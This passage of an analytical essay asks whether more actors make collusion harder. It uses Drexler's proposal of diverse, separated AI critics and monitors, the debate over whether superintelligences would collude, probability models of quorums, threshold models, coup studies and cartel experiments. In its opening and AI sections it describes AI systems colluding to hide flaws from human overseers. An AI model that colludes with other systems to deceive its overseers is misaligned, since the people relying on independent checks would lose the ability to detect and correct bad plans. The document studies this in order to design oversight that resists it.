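# Does increasing the number of actors make collusion harder?

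## The claim about numbers and the objection from dictatorships

Collusion is cooperation among actors against the interest of a party that relies on them to act separately. Firms that agree on a price collude against their customers, and ministers who plan a coup collude against their ruler. An actor here is a person, firm or AI system that decides for itself whether to take part. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether collusion gets harder as the number of actors grows, and AI safety researchers now ask this too. Larger groups are worse at keeping secrets, which suggests that it does, but they also give a plotter more people to recruit from.

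The claim and the objection both appeared in a short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of risks from AI. In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, posted *Applying superintelligence without collusion* there. He took most of it from section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length technical report that, as Drexler notes, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published in January 2019. In 2025 he republished the section in his newsletter as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Drexler recalls in the newsletter that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

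### What Drexler claimed

Drexler's argument concerns "oracles", AI systems that answer questions and do not pursue projects of their own. Suppose an oracle is far more capable than the people who consult it, and they cannot tell whether it is honest. They could ask other systems to check its answers, but if those systems are also dishonest, all of them might back the same lie. Many people in the field assumed they would, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in a comment on the post that twenty superintelligences would simply choose to cooperate with one another. Drexler answers that collusion depends on conditions, and that the people who build the systems choose most of them.

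He was careful to claim less about the number of actors than about their diversity and opposition. He wrote that the difficulty of collusion "tends to increase" as the actors become more diverse and more adversarial in their knowledge, situations and roles, which describes a general pattern. But he wrote only that increasing their number "can" make collusion more difficult. That means there are cases where it does, and leaves open others in which extra actors make no difference or even help the plot.

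*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that help collusion (A1 to A6) and six that disrupt it (B1 to B6). Each B condition reverses the A condition with the same number.

| | Helps collusion (A) | Disrupts collusion (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are few actors, so the plot has to take in only a few | There are many actors, so the plot has to take in many |
| 2 | The plot survives defectors, because part of the group is enough | The plot fails unless everyone joins |
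| 3 | The actors are alike, for example in their history and aims | The actors differ, and some have opposed aims |
| 4 | Any two actors can communicate freely | Information passes only through a few limited channels |
| 5 | The actors decide repeatedly and can see what the others did | The actors decide once and see little of what the others do |
| 6 | All of them know that these circumstances hold, and know that the others know | They lack shared knowledge of the circumstances that matter for strategy |

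Repetition (A5) helps a plot because its members can punish a cheat in the next round, provided they can see who cheated. Drexler removes repetition by giving a series of problems to a fixed model, which does not keep learning and has no memory of earlier problems, so each answer is a single move. Builders limit channels (B4) by deciding in advance what each component may send and to which others. For B6, they give each system the information its task requires and often leave out the wider setting.

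Drexler adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to do all this anyway. Several competing systems produce better proposals than one, and a mixed set of critics catches more bad ones. He therefore does not see the B conditions as a burdensome safety measure that developers would resist.

Adam Jermyn doubted that these conditions would be so easy to arrange. He expected many models to run on the internet, and he doubted that anyone could do much to limit communication between them there. He also pointed out that large language models share a great deal of knowledge because they train on a large share of all the text ever written. Drexler replied, in a comment collected on the forum in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, that each of these doubts shows only that one of the six mechanisms might fail in some settings. He was arguing against the belief that AI systems will always collude,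 and a single workable arrangement is enough to refute it. Jermyn thought this standard unhelpful, because people choosing which approaches to pursue need to know what is likely as well as what is possible.

Drexler is right about the logic and Jermyn about what a designer needs, and both points apply to the claim about numbers. It is close to undeniable that more actors can make collusion harder, but a designer deciding whether to add a fourth checker needs to know when adding one has that effect.

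### Why the number does not come alone

Two more terms help clarify Drexler's first condition. The pool is everyone a plotter could recruit, whether or not they join. The quorum is the smallest number of participants needed for the plot to succeed. If a palace has forty officials and any six of them could seize power, the pool is those forty officials and the quorum is six.

Condition B1, "large numbers of actors", is about the quorum, although its wording suggests the pool. Drexler explains in brackets that the required scope of collusion is large. Condition B2 links the quorum to the pool. If the plot fails unless everyone joins, the quorum is the whole pool, and each actor the designer adds raises both by one.

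If an AI system wants to get a flawed plan past five critics, and any one of them can stop the plan by pointing out the flaw, the plot needs all six systems. The pool and the quorum are therefore both six. Adding a sixth critic raises both to seven. The proposer then has one more system to win over and no new way to succeed, so the addition can only lower the plot's chance of success or leave it unchanged.

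Suppose the systems stay the same and only the approval rule changes, so that the plan goes ahead once any three critics approve it. The quorum is then four, the proposer plus three critics. Raising the number of critics from five to ten leaves the quorum at four but gives the proposer twice as many critics among which to find its three. The extra critics, though added for safety, may well help the plot.

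If every critic has a veto, one faulty critic can block a good plan. People who get too many false alarms will also start to ignore them, and the veto will then have no effect. Drexler writes only that any one critic "might" disrupt a deceptive collusion, and it would be hard to justify a much stronger claim.

Diversity (B3) also affects how many actors there are. Ten critics that run the same model on the same input will give the same answer, so if one covers up the flaw, all ten will. Drexler grants that copies always "collude" in this trivial sense, and he advises designers to treat a set of copies, for some purposes, as one source of information. By the definition of an actor given above, ten copies may therefore be closer to one actor than to ten, and the number of programs on a server can exceed the number of independent decisions a plot depends on.

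More actors make collusion harder when the plot needs all or most of them and they decide differently enough that one might defect when another would not. Drexler lists these as separate conditions, but B1 does little to hinder collusion without B2 and B3.

### The objection, and what became of it

One reader objected to the claim about numbers by pointing to dictatorships. When authoritarian leaders come to power, the reader wrote, they purge their inner circles (the senior officials and officers around them) to keep them small, because a larger circle makes it harder to stop a rebellious member from gathering enough allies for a coup. The reader cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book for general readers in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that leaders survive by rewarding the supporters they depend on.

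Here the inner circle is the pool and the critical mass is the quorum. The reader lets the pool grow but tacitly keeps the quorum fixed. On that assumption the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a general who needs three allies has a better chance of finding them among nineteen colleagues than among five. The same reasoning applied to the ten critics and the three approvals. In Drexler's terms, this case satisfies A2, since part of the group is enough, whereas he assumed the opposite when he argued for large numbers.

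The comment also does not separate what rulers do from why they do it. A ruler might purge the inner circle because a small one is safer, to get rid of a predecessor's friends, or because fewer supporters cost less to keep happy. Purges alone do not show that safety is the reason, and the comment included no other evidence that it is.

Drexler replied by asking whether the reader meant that increasing the number of AI actors *cannot* make collusion more difficult. He wrote that even among humans "defectors make large conspiracies more difficult", and that deliberate diversity among AI systems can almost guarantee that they fail to align with one another.

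The question fairly restores the qualifier, because a case in which numbers help a plot does not contradict a claim that they can hinder one. The remark about diversity changes the subject from how many actors there are to how different they are. Only the remark about human conspiracies addresses the objection directly, and Drexler gave no example to support it.

The reader called it a good point and agreed that having more actors is better in some systems, such as blockchains, but maintained that the opposite seems true in others. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and in the best-known design someone who wants to rewrite it needs more than half of the network's computing power. Each honest newcomer therefore increases the computing power a forger needs. The number of actors who must collude grows with the total number of actors, which is not the case in the palace.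 Neither Drexler nor the reader drew this distinction, and without it, more examples might not have settled their disagreement.

### Refusing, cheating and informing

Drexler's "defectors" could be actors who refuse, cheat, or inform. Refusing means declining to join the plot. Cheating means breaking the agreement for private gain, as when a cartel member quietly sells below the agreed price. Informing means telling the target about the plot.

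The size of the pool affects refusals and informers differently. If someone refuses, the plotter loses one recruit and can ask someone else, as long as the pool is larger than the quorum. But one informer is enough to end a plot that a hundred others have joined, provided that the target believes the report and acts on it in time. So when a ruler adds ten people to the inner circle, a plotter gains ten possible recruits, any of whom might go to the ruler instead. In the comment, the reader counted them only as possible recruits. Drexler may have had informers in mind when he replied, though he does not say so.

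In Drexler's arrangement, refusing to collude is also closer to informing than it is in a dictatorship. A minister who wants no part in a coup can say nothing, but a critic whose task is to report flaws in a plan must either hide a flaw or reveal it to the people in charge. Another reader of the post gave the example of twenty systems that are all tempted to deceive their users. If even one tells the truth, the users stop using those that lied, so the truthful systems survive. This assumes that the systems care about survival and that the users can tell which of them told the truth. Where both hold, each system has a reason to inform that a frightened minister may not have.

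Writers on coups and writers on conspiracies use "defect" in opposite senses. A minister who defects from the ruler joins the plot, while a plotter who defects from the plot helps the ruler, and the same general may do both within a week. The claim that larger groups produce more defectors could therefore mean that size endangers the ruler or that it protects him. It is safest to use "defection" only for leaving or betraying a plot, and to say that a disloyal minister joins one.

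### Why the answer matters for AI

Someone who builds a group of AI systems and wants to keep them from colluding faces the same problem as the dictator. Several safety proposals depend on that person succeeding. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes a scheme in which AI models compete to propose plans and to criticise them. Humans choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, which compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while other systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance with the rules, and report to people. If the critics and monitors collude with the systems they are supposed to check, the people in charge learn nothing from any of them.

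Drexler quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, as saying that worries about collusion are fairly widespread among the small group of people most interested in controlling AI, and have led people to dismiss many otherwise promising approaches. Drexler thinks one would need something like a theorem to justify dismissing those approaches.

The exchange about dictators leaves designers with the practical problem of how many AI checkers to use. A designer who follows the ruler's example will keep the number low, because each checker might be recruited into a plot. One who follows Drexler will add more checkers and make them as different from one another as possible, so that a plot would need to win over more systems.

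## How many must take part for a plot to succeed

A simple probability model shows when an extra actor hurts a plot and when it helps. Suppose a plotter invites everyone in a pool of n actors. Each joins independently with probability p, and the plot succeeds if enough join to reach the quorum. The model leaves out the risk that someone will report the plot during recruitment. It also does not fit actors that tend to make the same decision, such as copies of one AI model.

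### Everyone, a fixed number or a share

If a plot needs all n actors, and each joins independently with probability p, its chance of success is p to the power n. When each actor is 90% likely to join, the plot has a 59% chance of success with five actors, 12% with twenty and about 0.003% with a hundred. For the plot to have a 50% chance, each actor must be 87% likely to join if there are five, 97% if there are twenty and 99.3% if there are a hundred.

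The quorum depends on what the plotter wants as well as on the rules of the group. If a jury of twelve must be unanimous, someone who wants to bribe it into an acquittal has to win over all twelve jurors, but someone who only needs a deadlock has to win over one. Suppose each juror would independently take the bribe with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one would take it is 0.47 in a jury of six and 0.72 in a jury of twelve, so the larger jury is easier to deadlock, though harder to bribe into an acquittal.

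In other plots, the quorum stays the same however large the pool is. A team that seizes a radio station needs enough soldiers to overpower the guards and work the transmitter, and that number depends on the station and hardly at all on the size of the army. Suppose the team needs five soldiers, and each soldier would join with probability 0.2. In a pool of five, all of them would have to agree, and the chance of that is 0.0003. The chance of recruiting at least five rises to 0.03 in a pool of ten, 0.37 in a pool of twenty and 0.98 in a pool of fifty, where the plotter can expect ten to join and needs only half of them.

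When a ruling council decides by vote, the number of members needed for a plot to succeed is a fixed share of the council. Suppose a simple majority can remove the leader, and each member would vote for removal with probability p. If p is 0.4, the chance of a majority is 0.32 in a council of five, 0.15 in a council of 25 and 0.02 in a council of 101. If p is 0.6, the chance rises with council size, from 0.68 to 0.85 to 0.98. The share who vote for removal varies more by chance in a small council. In a large one it is nearly always close to p, so the result depends on whether p is above or below one half.

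The voting rule can therefore decide whether growth helps the plot. If the council requires two thirds, members with the same opinions of the leader (p = 0.6) are no longer willing enough for growth to help, and the chance of removal drops from 0.34 in a council of five to 0.08 in a council of 101.

When one actor is added to the pool and the quorum stays the same, the newcomer matters only if the plot would otherwise have been exactly one participant short. The chance of success therefore rises by p times the probability of that shortfall. If the quorum also rises by one, the newcomer matters only if the plot would otherwise have had exactly enough participants, because a refusal then makes it fail. The chance of success therefore falls by (1 − p) times the probability of having exactly enough. When the quorum is a share of the pool, some newcomers raise the quorum and others do not, so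 the chance of success moves up and down on its way towards 0 or 1.

The quorum can grow more slowly than the pool and still cancel the effect of size. With p = 0.2, a plot has roughly a 0.03 chance of succeeding whether it needs five people out of ten, eight out of twenty or sixteen out of fifty. A ruler who doubles the inner circle from ten to twenty is therefore about as safe as before if a coup now takes eight people instead of five.

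### The opening dispute in numbers

Suppose each actor would independently join a plot with probability 0.2, and the number of actors grows from ten to twenty. If the plot needs all of them, as Drexler assumed, its chance of success falls from about one in ten million to about one in a hundred trillion. If it needs any five, as in the reader's example of the dictator, its chance of success rises from 0.03 to 0.37.

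The safety of a blockchain, like that of the ruling council, depends on who joins. If most newcomers would help a forger, enlarging the network makes it less safe.

A designer of AI checkers can often use the approval rule to set how many checkers must collude for a plot to succeed. A dictator has only partial control over the equivalent number, because he can't dictate how many officers are needed to storm a palace.

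### When people join because others have

So far each actor's willingness has been a fixed number, but people often look at how many others have joined before they decide. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), the classic treatment, defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Thresholds differ from person to person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

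In a hypothetical crowd of a hundred people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join. The two crowds differ in only one person's threshold, so their average willingness to riot is almost the same.

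Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are no higher than x. If a share r is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd of a hundred whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, almost nobody is ready to begin. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just above that, it jumps to nearly a hundred, then declines slowly as the spread widens further.

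This complicates Drexler's advice to make the actors diverse. A diverse group is more likely to contain both someone who will start a plot and someone who will never join one. The person who will never join is enough to stop a plot that needs everyone, but if a plot needs only part of the group, diversity may supply the instigator it lacked. Drexler had in mind differences in aims and knowledge, not in threshold, but a designer who adds to those may well make thresholds more varied too.

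A larger crowd is also more likely to contain an instigator. Granovetter supposed that 1% of a city's people are instigators, with a threshold of zero, and that crowds of a hundred gather at random. The chance that such a crowd contains no instigator is 0.37. By the same arithmetic, the chance is 0.90 for a crowd of ten and about 0.00004 for a crowd of a thousand. Finding an instigator is a fixed-quorum problem with a quorum of one.

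A larger population also allows more attempts. If each crowd that gathers has a 0.1 chance of turning into a large riot, a town with one such crowd will probably stay quiet, while a city with ten has only a 0.35 chance of avoiding one. Seymour Spilerman studied the racial disorders of the 1960s in American cities and found that the size of the black population predicted disorder far better than local conditions did. Granovetter suggested that the greater number of crowds in larger populations might explain this, even if people were equally angry in every city.

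Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested the effect of group size directly by simulating groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 people. They set the average threshold at a quarter of the group and used the spread of thresholds at which Granovetter had found the jump. They also let people make mistakes, either joining before enough others had or dropping out when they would normally have stayed. Someone with a threshold of a quarter of the group had about a 0.7% chance per round of acting when nobody else had.

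Without mistakes, average participation was 8% in groups of ten and about a quarter in the larger groups. With mistakes, everyone in the groups of 1,000 joined within ten rounds, and everyone in the groups of 100 within 25. In the groups of ten, the outcome was still hard to predict after a hundred rounds. Macy and Evtushenko explain that small groups have wider gaps between their members' thresholds and fewer people to bridge a gap by mistake.

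The thresholds in these simulations were shares of the group, so a large group needed ten or a hundred times as many participants as a small one, yet it still got started more easily. The advantage of size would have been obvious if people had instead waited for a fixed number of others. The simulations are evidence against the idea that a larger pool of potential participants protects a target whenever the quorum grows with the pool. But in the model, everyone can see how many have joined, and anyone can drop out without penalty. Coup plotters hide their numbers until they move, and an officer who joins too early may face a firing squad, so the simulations fit open revolt better than secret recruitment.

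### Coups as coordination games

Coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, according to an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik cited in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026). Once plotters launch a coup, the rest of the army has to choose a side. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined why some attempts succeed and others fail, drawing on 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

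Singh sees a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition, in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, and so decides based on what the others seem likely to do. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) contrasts this with two older views that Singh rejects. The first is that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. The second is that it is a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

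Singh's formal model is the "battle of the sexes", a standard game in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather make the same choice than different ones. Suppose one commander favours the coup and another favours the government. Each gets 2 if they both end up on his preferred side, 1 if they both end up on the other side, and 0 if they fight each other. Let q be the pro-government commander's estimate of the chance that his colleague will join the coup. He gets q on average by joining and 2(1 − q) by staying loyal, so he does better to join if q is above two thirds. The commander who favours the coup does better to join if he thinks the chance that the other will join is above one third. Each commander's preference affects his threshold, but either will act against that preference if he is confident enough that the other will take the opposite side.

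Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) quotes Singh as saying that an officer choosing a side wants above all to avoid a civil war. He interviewed officers in Ghana who had fought for and against various coups, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. They seize a radio or television station and announce that they have already won. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that such claims are usually premature, but that commanders who believe them will support the junta and so put it in charge. Singh also credits a broadcast with ending a coup in Spain in 1981, when King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose it.

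On this account, a coup needs two different quorums. Taking the station requires a small team, and a larger army offers more people to recruit from. Holding power requires most of the armed forces to join or at least stand aside, so the number needed grows with the size of the army. The broadcast connects the two because it changes the willingness of everyone who hears it at the same time. If a hundred officers either all believe a broadcast or all disbelieve it, with even odds, the chance that all hundred go along is one half. If each decided independently with the same odds, the chance would be practically zero. A public signal can therefore remove much of the protection that large numbers give against a plot, even one that needs everyone.

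The failed Soviet coup of 1991 shows that the number of supporters may not decide whether a plot succeeds. Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that all the high-level officers backed it. According to Singh, Boris Yeltsin and his allies persuaded the army and the public that troops were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment. They lost despite having more force than Yeltsin, which is hard to explain if coups are decided by force, as battles are.

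Singh's statistical evidence is weaker than his case studies. According to a review in Australian Outlook, it rests on two patterns: coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and the outcomes of coups are linked over time. Singh explains the first by arguing that generals are better placed to shape what other officers expect. But generals also command more troops, so they would also succeed more often if coups were battles. He explains the second by arguing that a history of failed attempts makes officers doubt the next one. Rabinowitz replies that officers could just as easily blame those failures on the earlier plotters' incompetence, particularly if someone they respect leads the new attempt.

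Singh's choice of cases is also open to doubt, because seven of the eight he studied closely come from Ghana. Orbach adds two from outside Singh's period. In the plot against Hitler in July 1944, many officers wavered while they thought the whole army had joined, and even supporters began to desert after Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Expectations mattered in both cases, but Orbach argues that ideology determined what officers could believe. Few German soldiers would have followed a coup while Hitler lived, whatever the plotters told them, and nobody of importance in Japan could defy the emperor's explicit wish.

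The Turkish coup attempt of 2016 is a harder test of Singh's theory, since the plotters seized the state broadcaster and still lost. Singh attributes this to their having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement and failing to shut down CNN Türk in time to keep President Erdoğan off the air. Orbach gives more weight to the crowds that surrounded the tanks. Singh may be right about the broadcast, but if every failed coup is judged afterwards to have had a poor message, the theory could explain any failure. Testing it requires a way to judge the message before the outcome is known. Rabinowitz finds a similar problem in Ghana in 1967, where the plotters controlled the message but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them.

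Singh's two patterns do not involve a count of officers, so they cannot show whether a larger inner circle makes a coup easier. A broadcast works because each officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. Singh doubted that Twitter could do the same, because it spreads information privately. Without a public signal, plotters have to persuade people one at a time, and each additional person they need may refuse. Drexler's limits on communication and shared knowledge would leave AI systems without such a signal, so his case for large numbers depends on those limits as well as on the quorum.

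## Why larger cartels are harder to hold together, and how some last

A plot can fail even after enough actors have joined, because some of them may cheat. Economists have studied this most closely in price-fixing cartels, where every member can gain by undercutting the agreed price and taking customers from the rest. Cartels are illegal in most countries and courts won't enforce their agreements, so members have to make cheating unprofitable themselves.

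### How patient the members must be

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and buyers always choose the cheapest seller. At the agreed price, the cartel earns a total profit of V each period, and each firm gets V/n. A firm that undercuts the others by a penny serves the whole market and earns almost all of V for one period. The others then drop to competitive prices permanently, and no firm makes a profit again.

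Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm cares about later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next period is worth today. At a discount factor of 0.9, £100 in the next period is worth £90 now. A firm that always keeps to the agreement gets V/n now, an amount worth δV/n in the next period, δ²V/n in the one after, and so on, which adds up to V/(n(1 − δ)). A cheat gets V. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good as cheating if V/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ V, which simplifies to

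δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Fonseca and Normann (2012) explain in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* that a cheat can take the whole market's profit however many firms there are, while a loyal member's share shrinks as the number grows. For collusion to last, the discount factor must therefore be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.99 with a hundred.

Under the same condition, a cartel can hold together with at most 1/(1 − δ) members. A period is the time the other members take to notice a price cut and respond. If firms discount the future at 5% a year and take a year to respond, the limit is 21 members. If they take a month, it is 246. A large cartel that detects cheating quickly can therefore be more stable than a small one that detects it slowly.

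Since any one firm can take the whole market, this cartel needs every member to comply, as in Drexler's argument for large numbers.

### When firms choose quantities

Oil producers and mining companies decide how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where buyers take all of it. Economists call this Cournot competition, and use the name Bertrand competition for firms that set prices. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and all firms have the same constant cost per unit, the condition for a stable cartel becomes

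δ ≥ (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n).

| Firms | Discount factor needed when firms set prices | Discount factor needed when firms choose quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With three or more firms, the condition is milder under quantity competition than under price competition because a firm gains less by cheating. If each of five firms earns a profit of 100 per period in the cartel, a firm that cheats on price earns 500 in the period it cheats and nothing afterwards. A firm that cheats on quantity earns only 180, because its extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. But its punishment is also lighter, because competition among five quantity-setting firms still leaves each with 56 per period.

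With two firms, the lighter punishment matters more than the smaller gain from cheating. A firm that cheats earns 113 instead of 200, but it still earns 89 when the firms compete afterwards, so the firms need to be slightly more patient than two firms that set prices.

A cartel is harder to maintain when there are more firms, but quantity-setting firms also have a stronger reason to form one, because competition hurts them more as their number rises. On the same assumptions, a cartel raises each firm's profit by 12.5% if there are two firms, by 80% if there are five and by about 200% if there are ten.

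### Secret price cuts

Both conditions assume that every firm sees a price cut or extra output soon after it happens. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, doubted in 1964 that cartels could rely on this. *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026) quotes him as calling detecting secret price-cutting the "chief difficulty" of collusion.

A cartel member can cheat by secretly giving a large customer a discount while keeping its list price unchanged. Its rivals notice only that they have lost sales, which might also mean that demand has fallen. Suppose the cheating firm takes sixty customers. A single rival would lose all sixty and probably guess why. If there are twenty rivals, each loses three, which it could easily mistake for an ordinary bad week, and a firm that does suspect cheating has twenty other firms to consider.

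Slow detection lowers a cartel's effective discount factor, just as a longer period would. When cheating is secret, adding firms therefore hurts a cartel in two ways. It raises the discount factor needed to sustain collusion, and it slows detection, which lowers the effective discount factor.

Maymin argues that markets stay competitive because telling a cheat from a shift in demand is such a hard computing problem, and that AI is pushing them towards collusion by giving firms more computing power. The proof is weak support for this, because in the market it describes, all firms are supposed to charge the same price whatever the state of demand. They can also see one another's prices, so they could spot a cheat just by looking.

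### Silent markets in the laboratory

Few firms will describe their cartels to researchers, so economists study collusion by paying volunteers to act as firms. In most of these experiments the volunteers cannot talk, so they can collude only tacitly, by watching what the others do.

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, working paper 2001, journal version 2004) compared quantity-setting markets of two, three, four and five firms. It found some collusion between two firms. Three firms tended to produce the Nash equilibrium output, at which no firm could gain by changing its own output alone. In markets of four or five, firms never colluded.

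*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines the results of earlier experiments and reports two more with 368 participants. Tacit collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four, whether the firms set prices or quantities. The second drop was hard to establish. In a doctoral thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016), Horstmann had concluded from a similar analysis and two experiments that markets with three firms and four were equally competitive.

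Most experiments last a few dozen rounds, which may be too short for people to learn to collude. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran theirs for 1,200 rounds in *From Imitation to Collusion*. The markets became highly competitive within 50 rounds, but after about 100 the firms began to hold back output. Pairs eventually reached almost full collusion, and groups of three often came close. The players had learned to quickly match one another's output, so producing more was no longer profitable. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth also ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs again learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently.

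These experiments don't show whether collusion depends on the number of firms or on each firm's incentive to collude, because adding firms to an ordinary quantity market changes both. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the two. They measured the incentive as a firm's gain from colluding divided by the extra it could gain by cheating. In their ordinary markets, this ratio was 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four. In other markets, they kept it at 0.64 for two, three and four firms by making each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total output.

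The experiment had 360 people play for 20 rounds. In the ordinary markets, pairs colluded more than groups of four, as in earlier work. Once the incentives were equal, the number of firms had no direct effect on average output or profit. The only difference was that results varied more in smaller markets, so more of them looked collusive and more looked fiercely competitive.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that regulators should worry less about the number of firms and more about what they gain by colluding. Their result may not extend to collusion that requires every firm to cooperate. When firms compete by choosing quantities, one that produces too much lowers the price a little, and the others can still earn more than they would under competition. In a price cartel, one cheat is enough to ruin the agreement, so the number of firms that could cheat matters even if each has the same incentive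 to do so.

### What talking changes

Fonseca and Normann tested this harder case, price-setting, with groups of two, four, six and eight firms. In each round, every firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 simulated customers, and firms that tied for lowest split the profit. Each group played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 more with a minute of typed group chat before each round.

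| Firms | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Average price in the last five rounds with talk | Chance that a price of 100 lasted another round | Chance of returning to 100 from below 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 90.6 | 92% | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 63.0 | 95% | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 85% | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 38.7 | 78% | 1% |

Prices fell as the number of firms rose, whether or not the firms could talk. Talking raised the price in all 24 markets, by enough that eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that could not. In the eight-firm markets, the gain wore off, and the average price was down to 39 by the last five rounds.

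The discount-factor condition predicts these results poorly. From the twenty-first round of each phase, the chance of another round was 5/6, which serves as the discount factor. Under the formula, two, four or six firms could sustain collusion (six only just), but eight could not. Yet four firms hardly colluded without talking, even though the formula allowed it, and eight firms did collude when they talked. The formula gives the same threshold whether or not the firms talk, because nobody could enforce the players' promises.

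The condition determines only whether collusion could be stable once everyone expects it. The players also had to agree on a price and trust each other to charge it, and the chat helped them do that. A few players may have disliked breaking a promise, which the formula leaves out.

The last two columns of the table help explain why larger groups did worse. When two firms are both charging 100, the chance that they both do so again in the next round is 92%. If they decide independently, each firm stays at 100 with a probability of about 96%. The same calculation gives about 99% for each of four firms and 97% for each of six or eight. Individual firms in larger groups were therefore about as likely to stay at 100 as firms in pairs, but larger groups had more firms that might depart from it. Some of these departures may not have been cheating, because firms could also agree to take turns charging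 99.

Larger groups were also much worse at repairing a broken agreement. Groups of two firms whose price had dropped below 99 returned to 100 in the next round 19% of the time, compared with 1% for groups of eight. All the firms have to raise prices together, and any firm that goes first sells nothing until the rest follow.

The sample was small, with six markets of each size. When the firms could talk, prices showed a statistically significant downward trend across the four market sizes, but in direct comparisons only the two-firm and eight-firm markets had clearly different prices.

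Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for some groups of four, letting them talk in the first phase but not in the second. These groups still averaged a price of 67 after the chat ended, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Groups that stayed silent in both phases averaged below 6 in the second, so practice alone does not explain the difference. Cutting off communication therefore does little to stop collusion if the actors have already reached an understanding and can remember it.

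### Why counts of real cartels may mislead

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on cartels in 2006 and concluded that there is "no simple relationship between industry concentration and the likelihood of collusion" (quoted by Fonseca and Normann). A concentrated industry is one in which a few firms make most of the sales. Richard Posner found in 1970 that a large proportion of the cartels he studied were in industries that few people would have called highly concentrated, and George Hay and Daniel Kelley observed in 1974 that larger groups often conspired. These findings are surprising if larger groups find it harder to collude, because one would then expect most cartels to be small.

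Levenstein and Suslow later examined 81 international cartels active after 1990 and found that the number of participants had no significant effect on how stable a cartel was.

These researchers could study only cartels that authorities had discovered and prosecuted, and the firms in them had decided that a cartel was worth the risk. Two firms that can keep prices high without communicating have little reason to meet in secret, whereas firms in a larger industry may have no other way to raise prices.

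The prices in Fonseca and Normann's experiment show how this could distort a count of cartels. Talking raised the average price by about 43 points for two firms, 75 for four, 63 for six and 54 for eight. If a cartel could expect a fine worth 50 points, then on these averages two firms would not form one, but four, six or eight would. A researcher counting cartels would find none with two members, even though two firms charged 50 without talking and eight charged only 1.

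The peak in these gains at four firms is less certain than the fall in prices. The difference between two firms and four just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the gains for six and eight firms did not differ clearly from the gain for two. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) make the same argument in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, using quantity-setting markets of two, four and six firms. There too, two firms found it easier than larger groups did to collude without talking, which reduces their need for a cartel.

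Detection could also distort the count. A large cartel has more members who might inform the authorities, so prosecutors may catch more of the large ones. Fonseca and Normann find this plausible but knew of no research that documents it. However, a large cartel that collapses within weeks may never be noticed, and its absence from the data would make large cartels look more stable than they are.

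Prosecution records therefore don't reliably show which groups collude most easily, but they are good evidence that large cartels exist, and something must hold those cartels together.

### Punishing only the cheat

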